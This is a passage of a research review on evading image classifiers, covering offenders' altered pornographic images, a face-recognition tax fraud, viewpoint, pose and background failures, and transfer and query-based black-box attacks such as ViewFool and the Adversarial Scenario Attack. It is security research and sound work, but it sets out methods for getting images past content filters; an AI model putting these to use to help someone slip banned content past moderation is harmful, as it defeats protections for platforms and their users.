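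Raff and colleagues use their own judgement to rate how likely different attacks are. They put the probability of white-box evasion near zero, because an attacker with that much access probably has easier ways to do harm. For example, someone inside a hospital's systems who wants to change a diagnosis can edit the medical record instead of the scan. The published concept-level attack is white-box, so it falls into the category they dismiss. They rate evasion with partial or no inside knowledge as realistic. They also allow an exception for white-box attacks when a company ships its classifier inside a product, since anyone willing to take the product apart can get a copy. That exception could matter for image filters.

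### What offenders have done to image classifiers

The most detailed evidence on real offenders comes from *Stealthy Porn*, by Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019). Between March and August 2018, they collected about four million images from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban explicit content. People advertising sex apps, gambling sites and drugs still post pornographic pictures there, with a link or QR code in the picture, and alter them to get past the filters. Yuan and colleagues built a detector that looks for the contact details and then examines each person in the picture separately. They kept only images that had also got past at least one of four widely available detectors, including one from Google and one from Yahoo. This left 4,353 images, about one in a thousand.

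Anyone could see the alterations. The advertisers had added noise to 48.9% of the images, covered parts of 34.8%, rotated 24.9% and blurred 19.0%, sometimes in combination. These alterations got 35.6% of the images past all four detectors, and the best detector caught fewer than 40%. The alterations are less effective in general than these figures suggest, because the study excluded every altered image that all four detectors caught.

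Yuan and colleagues searched the whole collection for pictures that evaded all four detectors through almost invisible changes, which would suggest that somebody had computed gradients. They found none. To check that their own detector could catch such pictures, they used a standard gradient-based method to make 200 of them against Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model missed all 200, and theirs caught 196. They conclude that criminals probably relied on a fixed set of tricks.

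This is good evidence against the use of subtle, optimised changes. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of optimisation, because the search would not have singled out an optimised image with obvious changes or a newly generated scene. More than half of the images came from three campaigns, so the finding reflects the habits of rather few operators. It also predates modern image generators.

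The largest campaign posted 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were variants of a single picture. Blur, noise and greyscale alone already let these advertisers replace a blocked picture as readily as a concept-level attacker could.

People who pirate films and sport evade copyright filters by changing the picture drastically, which requires no knowledge of the filter. Gilmer and colleagues report that they commonly crop the picture or film a television screen, which changes the viewpoint and the surroundings at once. They also cite a press report of films hidden inside 360-degree videos.

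The most cited fraud against face recognition took place in China. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that a criminal group bought high-definition photographs on an online black market, used them to pass a government platform's identity check, and issued fake tax invoices worth US$76.2 million. The case is also in ATLAS, the US research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A copy of that entry, PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, adds that the group presented generated video to the service through a virtual camera.

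In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) describes the case as an adversarial attack with losses of over $77 million, but both parts of that description are doubtful. The newspaper's figure is the value of the invoices, which may differ from the money lost. The system also apparently recognised the right face, since the video showed the person whose identity the group had stolen. Its error was failing to detect that no live person was present. The accounts describe software that animates a photograph, but no optimisation against the recogniser.

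### Eight supposed real-world cases

Raff and colleagues examined eight cases presented as real-world attacks on machine learning, taken mainly from ATLAS, with others from prominent papers that advertise practical attacks. They counted a case as real only if it happened outside academia and someone intended harm. Few of the cases met that standard. Academics had carried out several, and in others a third party had found a weakness and reported it to the company.

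Three of the eight cases involve images, all of them faces. One is the tax fraud. In another, a company left the training data and code of a face-recognition service open to anyone, which would have allowed white-box attacks, but Raff and colleagues describe no attack that followed. The third is a sticker with a printed pattern that, worn on a hat, stops a camera from recognising the wearer. This case did involve optimisation, but it was a laboratory experiment, and the pattern worked much less well on other recognition models. Raff and colleagues add that the sticker would draw attention to someone trying to avoid notice.

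The case closest to the white-box worry involves antivirus software rather than images. Cylance included a list of features that marked a file as harmless. People could extract the list from the product and add those features to malicious files. Raff and colleagues regard robust machine learning as one of the few real remedies for this problem, because home users can obtain the program and study it. An image filter that runs on customers' phones would be exposed in the same way.

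Raff and colleagues excluded every case in which people beat a system through human effort alone, so the review can't show how common simple evasion is compared with sophisticated evasion. It does show that malicious attacks using machine learning were rare, even in a catalogue meant to collect them.

More recent entries don't change this much. ATLAS includes a physical attack on a commercial face-identification service, but MITRE's own red team, which attacks systems to test them, carried it out as an exercise (PromptRiskDB, *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*). In December 2025, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reported a new ATLAS case in which attackers used widely available face-swap tools to pass remote identity checks. The attackers were the red team of iProov, a biometrics firm with a commercial interest in the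 problem, and they worked in a test environment. MITRE's Christina Liaghati also presented recent malicious attacks at a US government event that September. Her examples in *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025) include attacks on the computing systems that host AI rather than on the model itself.

### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build AI systems support the sceptics' doubts about how much access attackers have. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024) surveyed 271 AI engineers, data engineers and others who work with AI, recruited in 2023. It compared the access that six common kinds of research attack assume with the access outsiders have in practice. Each kind of attack applied in some real settings, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is rarely available.

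*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. Raff and colleagues cite interviews with 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Twenty-five of 28 companies would be almost 90%, so both figures may come from the same small sample.

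None of these figures is a count of attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that practitioners neglect defences because the attackers they encounter use simple tactics. That is plausible, but people also neglect threats they cannot detect.

### Where the argument runs out

Successful evasion leaves few traces. For example, a moderator never sees a listing that the filter approved. Apruzzese and colleagues examined only phishing samples that the detector had marked as doubtful, so they would have missed any attack that produced a confident wrong answer. Their presentation ends with the words "We cannot prove it (yet)", referring to whether real attackers compute gradients.

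Later papers have repeated the claim without adding much evidence. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises it as a failure to identify any attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) again cites Apruzzese and co-authors to support the statement that there is no known case. Both papers concern software that monitors network traffic, which an attacker has much less freedom to shape than a photograph.

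How much the lack of known cases proves depends on what the attacker needs. Advertisers need an audience, and Yuan and colleagues could find the altered pictures because customers had to be able to find them too. If many sellers were using optimised images, someone searching public posts would have a fair chance of noticing. A saboteur or spy may need only one success and no audience, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that they aren't using such images.

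Trying images until one gets past a filter is easy only if failed attempts have few consequences. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social network might ban someone the first time they upload a prohibited picture. Strict bans make it more useful to prepare an image in advance against a substitute model, provided that the image also fools the real filter. They could therefore push the most determined attackers towards the methods that sceptics consider too laborious.

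Attacks can also become easier over time. Making a stolen photograph move convincingly was once specialist work, though the tax fraudsters managed it, and by late 2025 iProov's testers could rely on tools that anyone can get. The concept-level attack could become easier too. Image editors can already put a given object into a new scene on request, and AI coding agents can supply much of the skill needed to run published research code. Neither gives the attacker a copy of the victim model, though, and both also make plain guessing easier, since anyone can generate fifty ordinary variations of a picture as easily as one. Raff and colleagues accept that their conclusion won't hold forever. They expect adversarial attacks eventually to become the easiest way in as companies fix their conventional security, and they advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to prepare first.

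The documented evasions support the sceptics' view that attackers have easier methods, since offenders rotated, covered, cropped and re-filmed pictures without computing anything. But several of these methods change the angle, setting or appearance of a subject that people still recognise, and the concept-level attack relies on the same kind of variation. A platform that dismisses the attack as too elaborate still has a filter that fails on rotated pictures.

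## The case that the weakness exists without an attacker

The third view of the danger starts from the fact that classifiers are unreliable on unusual pictures, whether or not anybody wants them to fail. They learn from photographs that people chose to take, and people mostly photograph things upright, from a good angle and in their usual surroundings. The advertisers who rotated their pictures exploited a weakness the filters already had, and a holidaymaker who uploads a sideways photograph runs into it too.

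Chance alone can cause an image classifier to fail on the road. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a view that may have been unlike its training data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places attacks that change an object's pose on the boundary between adversarial robustness, which deals with deliberate errors, and out-of-distribution generalisation, which deals with performance on data unlike the training data.

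A photograph of an overturned bus differs from an ordinary one in pose, camera angle and surroundings. To find out which of these causes errors, researchers changed one and held the others fixed.

### Turning objects in an empty scene

Alcorn and colleagues isolated the effect of pose by using computer-generated objects instead of photographs. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 best, which were 20 vehicles and 10 street items such as traffic lights. They drew every object on a plain background in ImageNet's average colour, so that the surroundings gave no clue. Inception-v3, a Google network of the time, named 83% of ordinary views correctly. When the researchers turned each object at random and moved it around the frame, the network was right on only 3.09% of the pictures for the median object. The artificial look of the objects can't explain this drop, because the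 network's score on ordinary views was higher than the 77% it scored on ImageNet's own photographs.

That figure exaggerates the problem. The random positions ranged from close to the camera to far away, where an object fills little of the picture, and most of the correct answers came from the near positions. Random rotation also gives an upside-down bus as much weight as an upright one. Alcorn and colleagues call assigning an arbitrary pose to one of the classes an ill-posed task.

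In their second, more informative test, they started from poses in which the network classified the object correctly and changed one thing at a time. Tipping the object forwards or backwards to a random angle caused errors 83% of the time, and turning it left or right caused them 69% of the time. The nearest misclassified pose was typically only 8° to 10° from the correctly classified one.

The errors have two possible explanations, and both could be true. The training photographs may leave out unusual poses, or the networks may be fragile even around familiar ones. A comparison with the most similar training photographs gave some support to the first explanation. But some errors appeared when an object was rotated only 8° from a pose that the network classified correctly, which suggests that the networks are also fragile around familiar poses. If so, adding photographs of unusual poses to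 the training data would solve only part of the problem.

AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the first figure is little evidence of a shared blind spot. Only about a tenth of AlexNet's errors carried the same wrong label as Inception-v3's. Both networks generally failed on these pictures, as the third view predicts, rather than sharing specific mistakes.

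### Searching for bad camera positions

Few real objects come with a 3D model. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, therefore start from pictures of the object taken from many sides. They use the pictures to train a neural radiance field, a network that learns the colour and density at every point in space and can then draw the object from new positions. Six numbers describe a camera position $v$: three angles and three shifts. Let $R(v)$ be the picture from that position, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the classifier's loss for that label. ViewFool looks for a probability distribution $p$ over camera positions that solves

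$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)),y)\big] + \lambda H(p), \qquad H(p)=-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}[\log p(v)].$$

The first term is the average loss over positions drawn from $p$. The second term is the entropy $H(p)$, which increases as $p$ spreads out, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the solution would shrink to a single point, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

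ViewFool's search starts with a bell curve over camera positions, draws some positions from it, makes a picture from each and records the classifier's loss. It then moves and reshapes the curve to favour the positions with higher losses, and repeats. This needs only the classifier's outputs. Like the concept-level attack, ViewFool works with a distribution over views of one object, but it can only move the camera, not adjust individual pixels. Its successes therefore come from viewpoint alone, apart from any caused by flaws in the reconstruction.

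Those flaws are one reason to want a broad distribution, and another is that a photographer can't put a real camera in exactly the right place. A smudge in the reconstructed object might cause an error at a single position, but it is unlikely to cause errors across a whole range of positions. Dong and colleagues tested this on 100 computer-made objects, for which they could compare pictures of the reconstruction with pictures of the original.

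| Pictures shown to the classifier | Errors, ResNet-50 | Errors, ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction, random positions | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Reconstruction, region found without the entropy term | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Reconstruction, region found with it | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Original object, centre of the region found without the term | 87% | 77% |
| Original object, centre of the region found with it | 91% | 88% |

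The entropy term lowers the error rate on the reconstruction by about three percentage points but raises it by more than that on the original object. For ResNet-50 the increase is four objects out of 100, which could be chance. The eleven-point increase for ViT-B/16 is better evidence. Rotating the camera caused more errors than shifting it, with ResNet-50's error rate in the region at 84% when the search could only rotate the camera and 55% when it could only shift it.

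A single bell curve covers only one region of viewpoints, but an object can have several regions that cause errors. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced a successor, GMVFool, that searches with a mixture of bell curves. With five curves instead of one, ResNet-50's error rate barely changed (91.6% instead of 92.1%), although the entropy of the distribution rose from −10.17 to −0.69. If these entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual, the five-curve distribution covers thousands of times the volume of the single curve. The classifier therefore failed across large parts of the space around an object, not just at a few isolated viewpoints, and these parts were similar for different sofas.

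Ruan and colleagues then collected about 100,000 of these pictures, covering 1,000 computer-made objects, into a test set called ImageNet-V+. The best of 40 published networks trained on ImageNet scored 29.37% on it.

### Moving objects to other backgrounds

Background is easier to isolate, because one can cut an object out of a photograph and paste it into another. But this leaves rough edges, which may cause errors of their own. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, therefore pasted every object twice, once onto a background from another picture of the same class and once onto a background from a randomly chosen class. Both versions have rough edges, so any difference between them comes from the background. They used nine broad classes, including dogs, birds, insects and vehicles.

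Classifiers trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on images with random backgrounds, and those trained only on the nine classes were 13 to 22 points less accurate. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed still named the right class 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Relying on the background is not always a fault, since people also use context when an object is blurred or half hidden.

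Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would mislead the classifier about each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier output the background's class instead of the object's. Some backgrounds worked on many different objects. One background from the insect class made the classifier label about half of all the other objects "insect". But the more accurate networks depended less on background, which suggested that progress on ordinary benchmarks might slowly reduce the problem.

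### How newer models do

All these experiments used classifiers that are now old. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, have much larger and more varied training sets. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to descriptions, learned from 400 million pairs. It can classify a picture by choosing the label that fits it best.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result. It tested people and models on computer-made objects without a background, with two labels to choose from. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of five image-only networks scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude also did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. However, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored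 97.7%, so the weakness isn't inherent to neural networks.

The test was harder than a random sample of poses. Almost half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had already misclassified, and the wrong option for each was the label EfficientNet had given it. On the other rotated pictures, the best image-only network scored 82%. EfficientNet, trained on 300 million photographs, had misclassified only 14.5% of random rotations. That is far better than Inception-v3's result in 2018, though Alcorn and colleagues also moved their objects far from the camera.

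Some views that mislead models would also confuse people. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, studied camera positions where a small movement greatly changes a model's internal representation of the image. They divided these unstable views into "accidental" views, which hide an object's shape, such as a painting seen edge-on, and views that are rare in the training data. On pictures of real objects, CLIP was right 78.6% of the time for stable views, 68.5% for rare ones and 48.4% for accidental ones. Accidental views matter for safety because a car may encounter one, but they are of little use to an attacker who needs people to recognise the object. Which rare views were unstable mostly differed across the nine models in the study, whose agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

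Viewpoints found by searching for errors also lower the accuracy of vision-language models. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports poor results for CLIP and the similar model BLIP. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-4o with AdvDreamer, a method that needs only one photograph. It cuts out the object, estimates its 3D shape, turns it and puts it back into the scene. GPT-4o answered 75.4% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 56.3% after random turns and shifts, and 50.3% after changes chosen to fool a version of CLIP. Random changes alone therefore produced about three-quarters of the drop, as the third view would predict. But the altered pictures scored only about 2.5 out of 5 for realism, so poor image quality may explain some of the drop.

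The background problem persisted into 2026. Earlier tests used either matching or mismatched backgrounds, but Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the mismatch by degrees. They used ten standard classifiers to measure how similar classes were to each other, then pasted objects into scenes from steadily less similar classes. For all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points between the most related scenes and the least related. Natural scenes caused most of the drop. In some scenes with buildings or furniture, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew.

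Bersch and colleagues also examined how one vision transformer combines the evidence from a picture's patches. In some failures, many patches indicated the right object, but the final answer didn't reflect them. Using that evidence recovered up to 5.7 percentage points of accuracy on the pictures they studied. In most of the additional failures on unrelated backgrounds, however, few patches indicated the object.

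A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the background caused the errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests 18 variants of CLIP, attributes most failures to confusion between similar categories. This criticism applies to Bersch and colleagues' results, since their test has hundreds of narrow classes. It applies less to Xiao and colleagues' 87.5% figure, because they used nine broad classes and counted only answers that matched the background.

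Larger models may not solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models of a type that companies use for tasks such as content moderation. One test uses pictures of cars with a misleading background and a misleading object nearby. Performance on this test was almost unrelated to model size (a correlation of 0.05) but improved with the amount of training data (0.41). Carefully selected training data also worked better than the same amount of unfiltered data. This fits the claim that gaps in the training photographs matter more than the design of the network. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise traces the reliance on background to objects and scenes that often appear together in training pictures.

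Recent evidence on viewpoint comes mainly from tasks other than classification. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which robots controlled by vision-language models succeeded more than 90% of the time with the camera in its usual place and less than 30% after it moved. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), most models judged a task's progress less accurately when the pictures came from different angles. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped strong models such as GPT-5 only a little. None of these tests measured how well the strongest general-purpose models of 2026 name a single object from a bad angle, and Gemini's early result suggests some may do it well.

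### Average failure and worst-case failure

The experiments report two kinds of error rate, and the disagreement between the third view and its critics depends on the difference. Let $c$ stand for the conditions of a picture, meaning its viewpoint, pose and background, and let $e(c)$ be 1 if the classifier gets a given object wrong under those conditions and 0 otherwise. If $P$ is the distribution of conditions in ordinary use and $S$ is the set of conditions that an attacker can arrange, then

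$$\text{average failure} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}[e(c)], \qquad \text{worst-case failure} = \max_{c\in S} e(c).$$

A classifier that fails on one in a thousand pictures of a knife has an average failure rate of 0.1% for that knife, but its worst-case failure rate is 100%, because one failure is enough. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the classifier fail, which is a worst-case rate. Their figures of 6 to 22 points are averages.

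Error rates on random views fit neither definition. The 54% error rate in the ViewFool experiment shows how common bad viewing conditions are among the possible ones, and so how easily somebody could find one by guessing. It isn't the rate at which a street camera would fail, because street cameras don't film buses from random angles.

GMVFool's results for several networks show how far apart random and searched views can be:

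| Network | Errors on random views | Errors in the searched region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.2% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 92.1% |
| DeiT-B (a vision transformer) | 32.3% | 80.6% |
| Swin-B (a vision transformer) | 19.9% | 74.0% |

Swin-B makes less than a third as many errors as ResNet-50 on random views, but its error rate is only about a fifth lower when a search picks the views. Somebody who tested the two networks only on random views would conclude that the problem was mostly solved.

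A viewpoint that fools a classifier matters more outside the laboratory if nearby viewpoints fool it too. Suppose an attacker wants a security camera to see a bag from a particular viewpoint, and can control each of the three angles to within 10° either way, with all errors equally likely. If the classifier fails only when every angle is within 1° of its target, the attempt works with probability $(2/20)^3$, or one in a thousand. If it fails anywhere within 10°, the attempt works every time. Ordinary cameras are also more likely to land in a large region of bad viewpoints by accident than in a small one. A moving car that passes through a large region may get many frames wrong in a row, so that later frames can't correct the first mistake.

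AdvDreamer, which searches for object poses that a model misclassifies, provides a real example. On ImageNet photographs, a version of CLIP was right 98% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 62.6% after random turns and shifts, to an average of 54% over the region of poses that the search found, and to 18% at the centre of that region. Ruan and colleagues then filmed twelve real objects in poses that the search had chosen. The model got all of the digital versions wrong but was right on 51.3% of the video frames. That is much closer to the regional average than to the result at the centre, as one would expect if a person holding an object can't reproduce an exact pose. These objects were different from those in the photographs, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the model was right 100% of the time on the same twelve objects in their natural poses, so the fall to 51.3% is a serious failure,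 and it involved no altered pixels.

An attacker who uploads an image file has less need for a wide range of viewpoints that cause misclassification, because the file shows exactly the viewpoint they chose. A single such viewpoint is enough, provided that the platform's classifier also fails on it.

### An attacker chooses the conditions

Critics of the third view accept the experiments but reject the conclusion that attackers are a secondary concern. Testing a classifier on ordinary pictures measures how often it fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker can pick a rare condition that causes errors and use it every time, so attacks can succeed often even when the error rate in ordinary use is low. A company that removes human checks because of that low rate may make itself more vulnerable.

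Preventing accidents and preventing attacks also call for different priorities. To prevent accidents, a company should fix failures in order of how often they occur and how much harm they do. A pose that turns up once in ten million pictures would come near the bottom of that list, even though an attacker would find it useful.

Supporters of the third view can answer that the two problems overlap, because every common failure that a company removes is one that an attacker could have found by guessing. If attempts are independent, an attacker trying random views needs fewer than two attempts on average when the classifier fails on 64% of them. At a 20% failure rate the average is five attempts, and at 0.1% it is a thousand. The remaining failures are rarer and probably cover a narrower range of views, so an attacker has to search systematically and, on the street, aim more precisely.

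There is some evidence that training on random variation helps against adversarial examples. In the GMVFool study, extra training on randomly chosen views raised accuracy on views found by searching for bad ones from 9% to 34% for ResNet-50 and from 29% to 67% for ViT-B/16. Training on adversarial pictures can also help with ordinary ones. In *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) generated pictures meant to fool a classifier while staying true to their category. Four ImageNet networks misclassified 68% to 72% of them. In further experiments, adding such pictures to the training data made classifiers more accurate on ordinary test pictures.

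These gains reduce the attacker's options but don't remove them, since ResNet-50 still failed on two-thirds of the searched views. Unlike a camera, the concept-level attack can also steer the pixels towards a chosen label while it changes the view. Alcorn and colleagues reached a chosen wrong label by pose alone in 92% of attempts, but only because they chose from the 50 labels the classifier already gave each object most often. Zhang and colleagues picked their labels at random and still succeeded almost every time, which weak coverage of unusual views can't fully explain.

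The marketplace seller doesn't need that much control. An ordinary failure on a photograph with an odd angle or a busy tablecloth is enough. The third view is close to right for this kind of attacker, because better performance on unusual photographs would remove many of the easiest ways past the filter. That improvement would help less against someone who can compute an attack from the internals of the classifier, or of a model that makes the same mistakes.

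## Does the attack work without access to the model?

Companies that run image filters rarely publish their models, so most attackers have no white-box access. They can instead craft images on a substitute model and try them on the target, or develop the attack by querying the target directly. Zhang and colleagues tested only the first approach, known as transfer, and a second classifier rarely gave their images the chosen label. Two query attacks published in late 2026 succeed far more often, but their task is easier because the attacker edits a photograph they already have and any wrong label counts as success.

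### Transfer towards a chosen label

Zhang and colleagues took the images they had made against ResNet-50 and showed them to nine other ImageNet classifiers, four of them adversarially trained. A transfer counted only if the other classifier also gave the image the chosen label. These are the results for five of the nine:

| Classifier | Chosen label ranked first: conservative selection | Ranked first: aggressive selection | In the top five: conservative | In the top five: aggressive |
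| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.26% | 2.82% | 3.85% | 11.54% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.26% | 1.79% | 2.82% | 8.72% |
| VGG19 | 0.00% | 1.15% | 2.05% | 4.36% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.13% | 1.15% | 1.28% | 3.97% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 0.00% | 1.03% | 0.90% | 3.72% |

DenseNet-161 was the easiest of the nine classifiers to fool, with the attack succeeding on 22 of 780 images (2.82%). The higher success rates all come from the aggressive selection, in which annotators recognised the object 88.1% of the time. With the conservative selection, in which they recognised it 96.5% of the time, the attack succeeded on at most two of 780 images. Quoting the 2.82% and 96.5% figures together would be misleading because they describe different images.

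Getting a label into the top five helps an attacker little if the operator acts on the top label. But a classifier that guessed at random would put a given label in its top five only 0.5% of the time, so the images do keep some of their effect on another model.

Some of the 22 successes may have little to do with the attack. Seven of the 26 objects are dogs and four of the 30 chosen labels are dog breeds, so 28 of the 780 pairs only require the classifier to mistake a dog for another breed, which classifiers sometimes do with ordinary photographs. The published rates pool all pairs, so they don't show how many successes came from these 28. If most did, the attack would transfer even less well for someone who wants a rifle labelled "fountain pen".

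### Why the images stay tied to one model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rates to differences between classifiers' victim distributions. The attack draws its images from the overlap between the concept distribution and one classifier's victim distribution, but a second classifier's victim distribution may give those images a very low probability. The two victim distributions are sure to overlap only on images with strong visual evidence of the target class, which both classifiers recognise.

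A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose two classifiers each return "panda" when a panda score reaches 4, and compute that score as

$$\text{score}_1 = a + q_1, \qquad \text{score}_2 = a + q_2.$$

Here $a$ measures panda features that anyone can see, such as black eye patches. The quantity $q_1$ measures patterns that only the first classifier mistakes for a panda, and $q_2$ measures patterns that only the second one does. The attacker starts from a corgi and can inspect only the first classifier. An image with $a=0$ and $q_1=4$ fools that classifier and still looks exactly like the corgi, but the second classifier's score is 0. An image with $a=4$ fools both classifiers, but it also looks like a panda to people.

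The example also shows why the two selections differ. The conservative rule selects an image that barely reaches 4, perhaps with $a=1$ and $q_1=3$. The aggressive rule selects one that goes well past 4, perhaps with $a=2$ and $q_1=4$. That image gets closer to fooling the second classifier, and its subject looks less like the original dog.

Attacks designed for transfer do much better, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but they often add visible features of the target class to the picture. Zhang and colleagues conclude that very high transfer is impossible without damaging the object's identity. This fits the targeted results but is too strong as a general rule, since two networks trained on the same photographs may share some of their odd mistakes.

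The transfer rate also depends on which classifier the images are built against and whether they are built from a concept or a single image. Images built against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 transferred better to all eight of the other classifiers than images built against the ordinary one. DenseNet-161 ranked the chosen label first for 3.97% of the images from the adversarially trained model and in its top five for 15.38%. These images probably transfer better because adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that other networks don't respond to. Concept-level images also transferred better than single-image ones. With one candidate per pair, DenseNet-161 ranked the chosen label among its top 100 of 1,000 for 53.08% of the concept-level images and 26.67% of the single-image ones, compared with 10% for random guessing.

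### Transfer to any wrong label

The marketplace seller doesn't need a particular wrong label, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test untargeted transfer. Results for DiffAttack, one of the single-image attacks in their comparison, suggest that untargeted attacks transfer much better than targeted ones. In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran DiffAttack against ResNet-50, and ten other classifiers misclassified an average of 60.9% of the resulting images. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack against the same network, no other classifier returned the chosen label for more than 1.79% of the images. The two tests used different photographs and settings, and the classifiers in Pan and Chen's test got about 10.6% of the unaltered photographs wrong, but the difference in goal probably explains most of the gap.

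An untargeted attack can transfer between classifiers because it only has to weaken the evidence for the right label, and classifiers share much of that evidence. They can give different wrong labels, as Inception-v3 and AlexNet usually did on Alcorn and colleagues' rotated objects.

If a filter has only two labels, "allowed" and "prohibited", targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong label to reach. The targeted rates on ImageNet therefore probably understate how well concept-level images would transfer to such a filter, though nobody has published a measurement.

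The attacker also has to choose a good substitute without access to the victim model. Pan and colleagues' own attack made ConvNeXt misclassify 62.2% of images built against ResNet-50, but only 25.6% of those built against Inception-v3. All three networks were trained on the same 1,000 labels, whereas a private filter could differ more from the attacker's substitute, including in its labels.

Alecci, Conti and colleagues studied these differences in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), after they had wanted to test large companies' classifiers but didn't know what data to train a substitute on. They trained 72 networks on three two-label tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and varied the search engine that supplied the photographs, the balance between the two classes and the network design. They then tried seven optimised attacks, all of which altered existing pictures, between every pair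 of networks trained for the same task.

The attacks had little success when the substitute and the victim had different designs. In 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, a simple alteration such as blurring the picture or covering part of it beat the optimised attack, mostly when the designs differed. The networks were small and old even in 2023, and newer attacks transfer better. Still, the experiment suggests that benchmark figures overstate the success of an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's training.

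When a network was trained on four times as many pictures of one class as of the other, attacks easily made it classify the rare class as the common one, but hardly ever the reverse. This favours the seller, who wants a banned item to pass as permitted, because a platform probably has far more pictures of permitted goods than of banned ones. The operator can reduce this advantage by rebalancing the training data.

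### Searching with the victim's scores

An attacker who can query the victim doesn't need a good substitute. In September 2026, Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, introduced the Adversarial Scenario Attack, which looks for everyday edits that make a classifier err. A language model proposes changes to a photograph's background, its weather, or the material and colour of its subject, and an image editor carries them out. The attack then uses the victim's scores to measure how close each edited picture $x'$ came to an error:

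$$J(x') = \max_{c\neq y} F_c(x') - F_y(x').$$

Here $F_c(x')$ is the score for label $c$, and $y$ is the correct label. A value of −0.9 means that the classifier is still confidently right, −0.1 means that it is nearly wrong, and anything above zero is a success. The value therefore shows how close a failed edit came to succeeding, so the search can build on the more promising ones.

With at most 100 queries per photograph, the attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of photographs, depending on which of eight classifiers it targeted. It did best against the two adversarially trained classifiers. Successful attacks took about 6 to 14 queries on average. If failures are included and each used all 100 queries, the attack needed about 15 queries per success on ResNet-50 and 43 on MambaVision, the hardest to attack.

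The attack is also quick, taking about 26 seconds per image on a data-centre chip. It needs no training beforehand, whereas one of the earlier query attacks in the comparison needed about 19 hours of preparation.

The edited pictures also transferred to other classifiers. Those made against one of three source models caused errors in 52.7% to 56.9% of cases, averaged over eleven classifiers including the source model, or 48.9% to 53.8% without it. Song and colleagues then applied successful edits, unchanged, to 21,500 other photographs of the same classes. On average, classifiers got 42% to 44% of the results wrong, including any they would have got wrong without the edit. With edits found using the Swin transformer, Swin itself misclassified 37% of the new pictures, while ResNet-50 misclassified 49%. The search had therefore found scenes that confuse classifiers in general, as one would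 expect if these weaknesses exist without an attacker.

### Estimating the missing gradient

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, took a different approach in November 2026. They started from the equation behind the single-image version of the concept-level attack, but estimated the classifier's gradient from its scores. If $S(x)$ is the score that the attacker wants to raise, $u$ a random direction and $\eta$ a small number, then

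$$\frac{S(x+\eta u)-S(x)}{\eta} \approx \nabla S(x)\cdot u.$$

The attacker can compute the left side from scores alone, and the right side measures how much a step in the direction $u$ would help. Averaging over many directions gives a rough estimate of the gradient. Each direction takes at least one query, so this attack needs hundreds of queries, while the scenario attack often needs about ten.

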